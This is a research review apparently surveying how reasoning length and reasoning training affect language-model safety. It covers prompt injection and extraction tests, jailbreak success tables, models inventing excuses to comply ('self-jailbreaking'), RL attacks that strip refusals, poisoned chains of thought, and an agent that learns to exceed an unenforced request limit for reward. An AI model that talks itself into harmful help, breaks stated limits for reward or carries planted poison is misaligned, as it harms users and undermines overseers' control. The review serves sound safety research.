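At all but the lowest thinking level, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most thinking than on responses with a typical amount. The paper calls this "nerd sniping" and suggests that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker might cause such loops deliberately. This is compatible with thinking time helping on average, because a confusing prompt could produce both a long chain and a wrong answer. But the length of a particular chain is a poor guide to whether the model resisted the attack. Extra thinking can also hurt when there is no attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models become less accurate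 as their reasoning budget grows.

### The same test on open models

OpenAI's researchers were testing their own company's models and gave little detail about how they controlled thinking time. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on 12 open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing, a method anyone can copy. The researcher sets a number of thinking tokens, ends the chain of thought when it reaches that number, and prompts the model for a final answer. If the model is about to stop sooner, the researcher adds "Wait" so that it continues. The budgets ran from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

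The prompt-injection test used 500 prompts, each with a task, some text to work on and an unrelated question hidden in the text. In one prompt, the task was to interpret a law on financial fraud, and the hidden question was what books are mostly made of. Robustness was the share of hidden questions the model ignored. For QwQ-32B, it rose from about 35% with 100 tokens of thinking to about 75% with 16,000. The model's resistance to prompt extraction rose from about 60% to 80%.

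Refusal of harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of SORRY-Bench requests at every budget. This fits the distinction between clear and ambiguous rules. In the other two tests, the prompt explicitly told the model to ignore instructions in the data or to keep the secret, whereas in the harmful-request test the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

A flat line from 100 tokens upwards may seem to conflict with the evidence that Qwen3 is less safe with thinking on than off. Both could be true if the first few tokens of thinking have most of the effect, which would fit the early decisions reported in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*

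The improvement on injection may also be partly an artefact of the method. Stopping a reasoning model after 100 tokens can cut it off before it reaches the rule about ignoring instructions. Some of the rise from 35% to 75% could come from removing this handicap, and that part would be little evidence that a model that already thinks for a normal length of time would benefit from more.

### What changes when the attacker can read the chain

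All these results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues scored the chain of thought instead, the trend reversed, and robustness fell with more computation, which they call an inverse scaling law. On prompt injection, the robustness of DeepSeek's distilled 14B Qwen model fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. On prompt extraction, it fell by roughly 60%. For harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

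The argument behind it is short. Call a token "bad" if it reveals a secret or breaks a rule, and let pᵢ be the probability that token i is bad, given that no earlier token was. The chance that the first L tokens contain no bad token is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_L)

Each factor is at most 1, so a longer chain can never make this chance larger. Now suppose the risk at each step is at least p, whatever the model has written so far. Each factor is then at most 1 − p, the product is at most (1 − p)ᴸ, and

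P(at least one bad token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. The steps don't have to be independent, as they do in the similar formula for repeated attacks, but the risk must never fall below p. That is a strong assumption, because a model that has decided to ignore an injected question may have almost no chance of answering it later in the chain.

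The 14B model's risk of failure per token does seem to fall as its chains get longer. About 10% of the chains had failed by 100 tokens, but nearly a fifth had still not failed by 16,000. If the risk per token had stayed constant, practically all of them would have failed long before then. Assuming that the chains used their full budgets, the average risk per token after the first 100 tokens was about a tenth of the average during them.

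A bad token in the chain also doesn't always mean harm. In the example about books, the test looks for the word "paper", so a chain that mentions paper and then decides to ignore the question would count as a failure, even if the final answer was exactly what the user wanted. Wu and colleagues consider this part of the result less worrying in practice, because someone who injects instructions usually cares about what the model finally does. But if a visible chain contains a secret or harmful instructions, the attacker already has them.

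Hiding the chain removes much of this risk but not all of it, because some models call outside tools while they reason. The researchers simulated this with open models that had no built-in ability to use tools while reasoning. They told the models that they could make calls in the middle of their reasoning, then injected instructions to make unsafe calls. The robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also extract hidden chains from a model. In a public competition, participants revealed the reasoning of both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

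### Effort settings on newer models

Many newer models have a setting for reasoning effort, which makes the experiment easy to repeat. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) tried the same jailbreak on several models at different settings, using 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success, least thinking | Attack success, most thinking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.7% | 0.2% |
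| GPT-5 | 99.0% | about 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% | 95.2% |

With more thinking, the attack almost never worked on gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, but it worked more than twice as often on Qwen. GPT-5 was most robust at low effort, where the attack worked 33.7% of the time, and less robust at medium and high effort. The drop from 99.0% to 33.7% may reflect more than thinking time, because the paper also reports 99.0% for GPT-5 Chat, which it lists as a separate model. The Claude result is little evidence either way about the effect of thinking, because the model used only about 120 reasoning tokens at every setting.

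Hoang and colleagues attribute the gpt-oss result to deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to recall and apply safety rules in the chain of thought. In terms of the four conditions, such a model has learned its specification and can use the extra time to consult it. Deliberative alignment can't be the whole explanation, since they say GPT-5 had the same kind of training.

More reasoning effort can help a model handle harmful requests safely when the harm is hard to notice. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through long books and asked a neutral question that required the model to put them together. With 64,000 tokens of text, the larger gpt-oss-120b responded safely 12% of the time at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Given only the fragments,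 it responded safely 72%, 91% and 92% of the time. "Safely" is a generous label here because it covers every response that the judge scored below the maximum for harm.

The chains of thought suggest why. In tests of gpt-oss-20b with 16,000 tokens of text, 72.7% of responses at low effort combined the fragments without recognising that the result was harmful, compared with 13.0% at high effort. Models nearly always refused the same requests when they appeared whole, so the rule was clear enough, but the models needed more thinking to see that it applied. This is another example of the fourth condition, and it suggests that "harmful requests" is too broad a category for predicting when thinking will help.

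Even on gpt-oss, the benefit depends on the attack. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two attacks that targeted the model's reasoning about safety succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More thinking is unlikely to be a reliable defence against attacks that exploit the reasoning itself, as these two and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking do.

Even with a clear rule to follow, a model may gain little robustness from more thinking. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections, then tested this attacker on GPT-5.6-Terra acting as an agent. The attacker's success rate was 19.4% at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. When it had ten tries, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. More thinking helped slightly, but far less than it helped QwQ-32B against fixed injections. The researchers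 didn't retrain the attacker for each setting, and one trained against high effort might have closed the gap.

### The RICH hypothesis

The results may be mixed because a model can apply a rule only to an input it has understood. McDonald and colleagues proposed this idea in October 2025 as the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. A model that is already fairly robust should therefore gain more from thinking than a fragile one.

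Their example is an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. A vision model with no training against such attacks described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When the researchers gave that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked what the picture showed, it answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. The description didn't mention a bird, so more reasoning couldn't recover it. A more robust vision model described a black bird in water. Given that description, Claude answered incorrectly at low effort and correctly at high effort.

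To test the hypothesis, they compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text. The original had no adversarial training, FARE had a little and Delta2 had a lot. The attack used the model's weights to change the pixels step by step to make the model give a wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. The defence was a text description of the true object, with an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. They repeated the description to increase computation. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, over four images and three kinds of question.

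| Model | No description | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. However, most of its gain came from adding the description in the first place. The further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps could be noise, given standard errors of 9.8 and 8.4. Repeating part of a prompt is also very different from reasoning, and none of the three models is a reasoning model.

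Two further tests are closer to the original claim. In one, the models classified 200 of the images altered to fool Bard, with and without a chain of thought. Using a chain of thought raised accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE and from 38.0% to 44.5% for the original LLaVA. Only the gains for Delta2 and FARE met the paper's threshold for statistical significance, but with 200 images, LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points isn't very different from FARE's 9.5. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, which suggests that size alone doesn't produce the benefit.

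The other test used a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, and controlled the length of its thinking with budget forcing, up to thousands of tokens. Longer thinking gave the model little protection against altered images at first, but improved its accuracy significantly after the researchers retrained its image-processing component to resist attacks. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because the test changed the robustness of a single model without changing its reasoning training.

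But a more robust model doesn't always gain more from thinking. Of several retrained versions, some that were more robust at the start gained less. The researchers suggest that training had already given these versions most of the improvement that thinking could otherwise have provided.

The new experiments all use images, so it is unclear how far the hypothesis applies to text. It fits the o1 results reasonably well, since the many-shot attacks and injected web pages were in ordinary language, and thinking helped much more against them than against altered images. It fits the soft-token results less well. Soft tokens resemble nothing in a model's training data, yet Zaremba and colleagues found that thinking helped against them on nearly every task. This may be because a few soft tokens leave the rest of the prompt intact, including the rule and the problem, whereas an altered image can corrupt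 all the model's information about what the image shows.

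## Can reasoning training undo a model's refusals?

Reasoning training changes the weights that produce a model's refusals, whereas the experiments on thinking time left the models' weights unchanged. Several groups have compared chat models that refuse harmful requests with versions of those models trained to reason. Refusals usually weakened, but the loss ranged from almost none of them to nearly all.

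### Models that talk themselves into complying

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) study models that invent an innocent reason for a harmful request when the user gave none. In one example, the user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model writes in its chain of thought that this is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and supplies the plan. In other cases, the invented reason is that the request is for a story, the user is a student, or the user lives somewhere with different laws.

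The researchers tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models on mathematics, science or code, by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. Each model answered the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark after 500 tokens of thinking. GPT-5 scored the final answers for harm from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more counted as a success for the attacker. The success rate was between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models and below 5% for their non-reasoning counterparts.

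Not all of these pairs are true before-and-after comparisons. Yong and Bach compare NVIDIA's Nemotron model with the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct, but NVIDIA trained Nemotron from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B Qwen model, which came from a mathematics base model. The s1.1 models allow a more direct comparison because their developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct, which does refuse, on only 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. The 7B version then gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the requests. Typical excuses such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" don't appear in its training data, so the model didn't copy them from there.

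The low threshold makes the success rates higher than they would be under a stricter standard. A score of 2 is for answers that are mostly unhelpful but contain one non-trivial detail, or that give only vague guidance. An 80% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the answers would be much use to a criminal. But the researchers applied the same threshold to the non-reasoning models, so it can't explain the whole gap. Many of the answers also scored above the threshold. In 102 cases of self-jailbreaking by s1.1-7B that the researchers checked by hand, about 90% of the answers scored 3, which means an accurate outline with some specific details.

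The effect of the 500-token cap is harder to judge. Reasoning models often generate thousands of tokens before answering. A model that is cut off early may comply with a harmful request before its reasoning reaches grounds for refusing, but it also has less room to produce a justification for complying. Wu and colleagues found that thinking length made little difference to Qwen3-8B's refusals, but Qwen3 had safety training that s1.1 lacked.

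Self-jailbreaking explains only some of the failures. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model justifies complying. GPT-5 classified the chains, with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall against the researchers' own labels on 250 chains.

### What the excuses do inside the model

The models still seem able to identify the requests as harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models to label each StrongREJECT request as safe or unsafe, they labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This test provides limited evidence because every request was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

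To see what changed, the researchers found two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-Instruct, much as Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. One tracks whether the model complies, and the other how harmful it perceives a request to be. At the last token of the prompt, before any thinking, s1.1-7B scored much higher on the compliance direction than the Qwen model it came from.

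The excuses then add to this effect. Whenever s1.1-7B wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, the researchers made it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, keeping everything before it the same. On average, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. The researchers could also reverse the effect by pushing the model's activations towards "harmful" just after an excuse. The stronger the push, the more often the model refused.

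This is good evidence that the excuses, when present, help cause the harmful answers. It is less clear how strongly s1.1 represents a request as harmful before it starts thinking. The model appeared to represent the StrongREJECT requests as safe when the researchers computed the harmfulness direction from response tokens, but as unsafe when they used prompt tokens. With either method, the measured harmfulness fell at the excuses.

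### Repairing the damage with 50 examples

In the same study, Yong and Bach restored the model's refusals with a small amount of safety data. They added 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety reasoning examples, to the 1,000 worked solutions and trained again from Qwen2.5-Instruct. In each of the 50, the chain of thought recalls a usage policy, explains how the request breaks it, and refuses. The new model refused more than 95% of the StrongREJECT requests, and its accuracy in mathematics and science didn't suffer. A Llama model showed a similar improvement.

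| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama 8B, reasoning-trained | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain StrongREJECT requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Requests in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak (varied jailbreaks) | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Safety training restores refusals less well when harmful requests are disguised, and adding more data of the same kind helps little. A model trained on the whole STAR-1 set still failed on 21.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so Yong and Bach suggest that safety data should include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests. These attacks were all fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the model would probably succeed more often.

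About 37% of the repaired model's safe outputs still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, an excuse for answering, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score had fallen, so an excuse was no longer enough to make it answer. The study doesn't report whether the repair increased over-refusal.

Still, the result suggests that a small change to the training data would have preserved most of s1.1's refusals. The model was trained only on worked solutions, as open reasoning models often are. Safety-training methods that use more data reach lower attack success rates.

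### Reasoning-induced misalignment

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it reasoning-induced misalignment when harmful answers increase with stronger reasoning, whether from turning thinking on or from training. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and the researchers counted only scores of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful, a stricter standard than Yong and Bach's.

The first experiment compared four Qwen3 models with thinking off and on. Each table cell gives the rate of harmful answers with thinking off, then on.

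| Model | HEx-PHI (300 requests) | HarmBench (200) | AgentHarm (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 15.4% → 22.9% | 13.5% → 22.6% | 25.0% → 30.8% |
| 8B | 9.8% → 15.7% | 14.5% → 19.0% | 23.1% → 26.9% |
| 32B | 7.6% → 23.1% | 4.5% → 30.2% | 13.5% → 28.9% |
| 30B-A3B | 7.4% → 14.1% | 10.5% → 15.3% | 17.3% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all twelve comparisons, although the smaller increases on AgentHarm amount to two requests. This agrees with most of the other tests of Qwen3, but not with the *SafeRBench* results for mid-sized models. The increase also doesn't depend on the model getting better at mathematics. Thinking raised the 30B-A3B model's accuracy on the mathematics tests only from 41.7% to 42.1%, while its harmful answers on HEx-PHI nearly doubled.

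Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned eight models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and four were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. After training on bare arithmetic, the rate of harmful answers to HEx-PHI rose by an average of 0.94 percentage points. It rose by 0.96 points after MATH500, a set of varied problems, and by about 5 points after GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps.

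The researchers conclude that harder problems do more damage because they require more varied reasoning. But GSM8K also has over 7,400 problems, while the other sets have 401 and 500. The models went through GSM8K only three times and the other sets seven times, but they still saw six to eight times as many examples from GSM8K, so the extra damage could come from the extra training. Qwen3-4B also doesn't fit the pattern, because its rate rose most, by 12.2 points, after training on the bare arithmetic, which has no chains of thought.

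### The copy-and-paste control

A better test of whether reasoning is responsible kept the GSM8K stories but replaced the questions. In one story, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The original question is how many clips she sold altogether. The new question is what she sold, and the model can copy the answer, "clips", from the text. Training on the original questions raised harmful answers by an average of 5.27 points, while training on the new ones changed them by −0.05.

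In another experiment, Yan and colleagues compared two kinds of long chain for the GSM8K problems. They had noticed that Qwen3 used similar shortcuts in mathematics and in answers to harmful requests, such as trying to confirm a first guess, relying on a familiar pattern or following only part of the instructions. They used a language model to add these shortcuts to one copy of the chains and remove them from another, keeping the length about the same. The table gives the change in harmful answers, in percentage points, after each kind of training.

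| Model | GSM8K | Copy-and-paste | Long chains, shortcuts removed | Long chains, shortcuts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −2.2 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.8 | −0.6 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +7.2 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | −4.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 | −3.7 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.6 | +13.3 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
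| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |

The average of −0.05 for copy-and-paste combines very different results. Six models became safer, while Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, both from the same company, became much less safe. Most of the loss of safety in those two came from fine-tuning that involved no reasoning. Still, all eight models were 3.3 to 10.9 points less safe after the original questions than after the copying questions. That consistency is better evidence than the average, although the copying answers were also shorter, which could explain some of the difference.

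In the long chains, content seems to matter more than length. Training on chains without shortcuts made five of the eight models safer, while training on chains with them made all eight less safe. Mixtral is again an exception, since it became far less safe either way.

However, the categories behind the added shortcuts included making up facts, copying without attribution and gaming an evaluation. Other researchers have found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave much more widely, which they call emergent misalignment. Yan and colleagues say their finding is different because their chains contain nothing harmful and still reach correct answers. But teaching a model to take shortcuts may be closer to emergent misalignment than to ordinary mathematics training, so the increases of over 20 points are probably larger than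 ordinary worked solutions would produce.

### Neurons that serve both reasoning and safety

Yan and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs because reasoning and safety rely on some of the same neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. To find neurons important for safety, they paired each HEx-PHI request with a copy that stated a criminal purpose, such as using the information for money laundering. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 22.9% of the originals but only 5% of the copies, so the neurons more active on the copies were candidates for producing refusals.

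Switching these neurons off raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13.3 points, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the random neurons. Refusal and mathematical ability evidently both depend on these neurons, though some of them may respond more to words about crime and profit than to harm itself.

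The researchers then measured how much training strengthened the neurons' response to mathematics while weakening their response to harmful requests. Their measure is the harmonic mean of the two changes:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the average fall in activation on harmful requests, b is the average rise on mathematics, and both are normalised. The score is high only if both changes are large. For example, if a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the score is 0.16, below their ordinary average of 0.25.

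Over eight checkpoints from the training of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the change in harmful answers. The correlation averaged 0.65 over four dense models, compared with 0.06 for random neurons, but was only 0.30 for Phi3.5-Mini. Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The result is therefore consistent with shared neurons but doesn't prove that competition for them causes the damage.

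### Is this just forgetting?

Neural networks often lose earlier skills when they learn something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even without reasoning training, so forgetting alone might explain all these results.

Yong and Bach argue that reasoning training doesn't undo a model's refusals, because their models still recognise harmful requests. But models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could lose its tendency to refuse and still recognise that a request is harmful. The higher compliance score before s1.1 starts thinking and the many failures that involve no excuse are both consistent with this.

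Their argument is stronger for models run without a chain of thought. They cite earlier research in which reasoning models became substantially safer when forced not to think. If training had erased the refusals, skipping the chain wouldn't bring them back, whereas a model without a chain can't write out excuses for complying. Yan and colleagues found a related effect in Qwen3-4B. With thinking off, the model receives an empty thinking block, and its activations in that block separate the requests it will refuse from those it will answer. With thinking on, the activations for the two kinds of request overlap in the chain of thought.

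Some damage remains with thinking turned off, though. After training on GSM8K, the signal at Qwen3-4B's empty thinking block was 44% weaker. Yan and colleagues see reasoning-induced misalignment as a form of forgetting, and they think the shared neurons are why reasoning training causes more of it than copying does.

The evidence therefore suggests that reasoning training weakens refusals in two ways. It makes the model more compliant before it starts reasoning, much as other fine-tuning can, and the chain of thought can then produce arguments that override the model's remaining tendency to refuse. How much each contributes probably depends on the model and the training data. No comparable analysis of the chains of thought exists for OLMo 3, where the gap between the reasoning branch and the ordinary one appeared at the imitation stage.

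### When breaking a rule earns more reward

None of these studies rewarded the models for doing anything wrong. Reinforcement learning can do more direct damage when breaking a rule is the best way to earn the reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO to act as an agent in simulated workflows. In one workflow, the agent completed jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, and its instructions limited how many it could send. Nothing enforced the limit, so the agent could finish more work and earn a higher reward by exceeding it.

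The agent broke the limit for a higher reward in 12.5% of attempts before training and in 70.8% after training on the task reward alone. It also did more real work, so a developer who looked only at output would have seen an improvement. When tasks where breaking the limit raised the reward made up only a quarter of the training data, the rate still reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty, λ, from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule. The best strategy that follows the rules earns more than the best one that breaks them if

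λ > V_break − V_follow

where the two V terms are the highest task rewards available with and without breaking a rule. Trained this way from the start, the agent never broke the limit for profit in 48 attempts, and it still did slightly more work than before training. Adding the penalty after the agent had learned to break the rules removed only part of the problem.

This concerns an agent's obedience to stated limits, not refusals of harmful requests. It also can't explain self-jailbreaking after mathematics training, because helping with a crime earns no reward on a mathematics problem. However, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train agents, and the training tasks may contain unnoticed conflicts between the reward and the instructions. A reward that accurately measures useful work could then still teach a model to ignore its instructions.

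### Using reinforcement learning to remove refusals

An attacker can deliberately reward harmful behaviour. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on 64 harmful requests, using a language model to give higher rewards to more harmful answers. Although "RLVR" stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the rewards here are a language model's ratings, not the results of a program checking the answers. The attacker doesn't have to supply any harmful answers, because GRPO trains each model on its own answers.

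After reinforcement learning, 96% of the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests received the maximum harm score. Training the same models to imitate harmful answers to the 64 requests instead produced a rate of about 85%. Imitation also did more damage to some models' other abilities. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on three ordinary tests fell from 78.3% to 66.1% after imitation, but rose to 80.9% after reinforcement learning.

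The chain of thought gave Qwen3-8B some protection. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the attack succeeded 69.7% of the time with a chain of thought and 91.5% without one. Qwen3's developers had given the model safety training, and its chain of thought still contained ethical objections that led to refusals. When Liu and colleagues also rewarded harmful content in the chain of thought, the success rate with a chain of thought rose to 84.0%, and the model planned harmful answers there. A chain of thought can apparently support or undermine a refusal, depending on what the model has learned to write in it.

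In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced the training data to a single, fairly mild prompt about misinformation. They tested this approach on 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including ordinary chat models and reasoning models. For gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 13% to 93%, with increases across most of the benchmark's 44 categories of harm. On StrongREJECT, it rose from zero to only 46%, so the size of the effect depends on the test.

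They also multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its ordinary ability that it kept. On this measure, the single prompt averaged 79%, compared with 69% for public versions of the models in which others had removed the refusal direction. The one prompt affected many kinds of request, which suggests that refusals of different harms depend on something shared. This may also be why 50 safety examples could restore so many refusals.

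Both attacks require white-box access, because the attacker has to train the model. Such an attacker could already remove refusals in other ways, so these attacks mainly reduce the amount of data needed and how much ability the model loses. The results show how fragile refusals are when training targets them, but give little evidence about how often harmless training damages them by accident.

### Poisoned chains of thought

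An attacker who can't train a model may still be able to influence what others train it on. Developers often download worked solutions from public collections, and the most popular collection listed in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) had 76,000 downloads a month. An attacker could upload a useful collection with some altered examples, or a model trained on them, and wait for someone to use it.

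Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, altered only the chains of thought and left the questions and final answers correct. The poison is hard to notice because chains are long and often contain wrong turns anyway. In their examples, the chain starts with one problem, includes a claim that it is equivalent to another, and continues with a solution to the second. For example, a chain about factorials might switch to a product of Fibonacci numbers.

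They added these examples to the 1,000 worked solutions used to train the s1 models, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data. At the highest dose, when poisoned examples made up about 17% of the training data, 63.75% of the model's reasoning chains ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of its answers did. In most of the cases where the chain ended on the wrong problem, the model still answered the right one.

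The researchers found only 17 of 680 outputs in which the model argued against the false equivalence. More often, it returned to the original problem when it began its answer. The training examples may have taught it to ignore the poisoned chain, because each one followed a misleading chain with a correct answer. When the researchers also poisoned the answers for one problem in a sequence, 84% of the model's answers to that problem were wrong. Poisoned answers train the model directly to produce the result the attacker wants, so the attack no longer depends on the model relying on its chain.

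Chaudhari and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later got much better results without changing any questions or answers. They added material to otherwise sound reasoning chains. For example, they altered chains about organic chemistry so that a model trained on them would promote a particular product when asked about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on subjects that weren't in the training data, and it also worked for inserting vulnerabilities into code. The poisoned data improved scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10% to 15%, which would give developers a reason to use it.

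The results probably differ because this poison doesn't conflict with the correct answer. A model has to ignore a chain about Fibonacci numbers to answer a factorial question correctly, but it can solve a chemistry problem while learning to recommend a product. Neither study tried to remove refusals, but if the same reasoning applies, chains that solve mathematics problems correctly while modelling a careless attitude to rules would be harder to resist than chains with false steps. The experiment with added shortcuts is consistent with this.

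Poisoned examples are difficult to filter out. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to flag examples whose question, reasoning chain and answer didn't fit together. It caught 63.8% of one poisoned set, but it also flagged 43.9% of the clean examples, because useful chains often contain mistakes and changes of direction. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise found that language models could detect their poisoned examples only by discarding much of the clean data.

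## When does a reasoning model decide to refuse?

More thinking time barely changed how often Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests. One possible explanation is that the model settles on refusing or complying before it starts to think, in which case a longer chain of thought would have little effect on refusals. If the outcome instead depends on the chain of thought, better reasoning could improve refusals, but an attacker who influences that reasoning could also prevent them. Researchers have found evidence for both views, partly because some define the decision by when they can predict the outcome and others by when they can still change it.

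### Predicting refusal from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly disguised jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless prompts, most of which resemble harmful ones. Four classifiers judged each final answer without seeing the chain of thought, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it one.

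The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict from the first token of the chain whether the model would eventually refuse. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model.

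A second probe, given only the text of the first token, did little better than guessing. On harmful and harmless prompts together, it scored 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the probe that used activations. Probes at earlier positions predicted poorly through most of the prompt but much better near its end, so the signal forms as the model finishes processing it.

Predicting refusal from the activations at the first token doesn't show that the model has already decided. Those activations carry information about the whole prompt, and some prompts are more obviously harmful than others, so refusal could be predictable even if the model decides later. The control with the token's text doesn't rule this out.

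Ri and colleagues also measured how well the activations separate refusals from compliance at 100 evenly spaced points along the chain:

J(t) = (distance between the two groups' average activations)² / variance within the groups

Separation was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the chain and rose again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including Qwen3-32B. The dip could occur even if the models did not become undecided, because activations in the middle of a chain depend heavily on the words the model is writing at that point. This could increase the variance within each group and hide a difference that is still there.

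### What thinking changes

To test how much the rest of the chain matters, the researchers sampled eight chains for each prompt and cut them off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length. From each cut chain, they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

continuation variance = mean of 4q(1 − q)

When half the answers are refusals, q is 0.5 and the value is 1. When seven of the eight are refusals, the value is 4 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.44, and when all or none are, it is 0. A model that decided whether to refuse each time by tossing a fair coin would average 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

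The average variance was below 0.2 for all four models after only 20% of the chain, and it fell further as the chain got longer. An average just under 0.2 would result if, for example, 45% of the cut chains gave a seven-to-one split and the rest gave unanimous answers.

Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly continues a course set early, but continuation variance only measures whether answers from the same partial chain agree. A model that always refused after 20% of its chain and always complied after the full chain would have zero variance at both points. The measure also can't show how much the first 20% contributed.

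Turning thinking off is a more direct test. The researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Thinking made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, while gpt-oss refused more of both. No model reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal with thinking on. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

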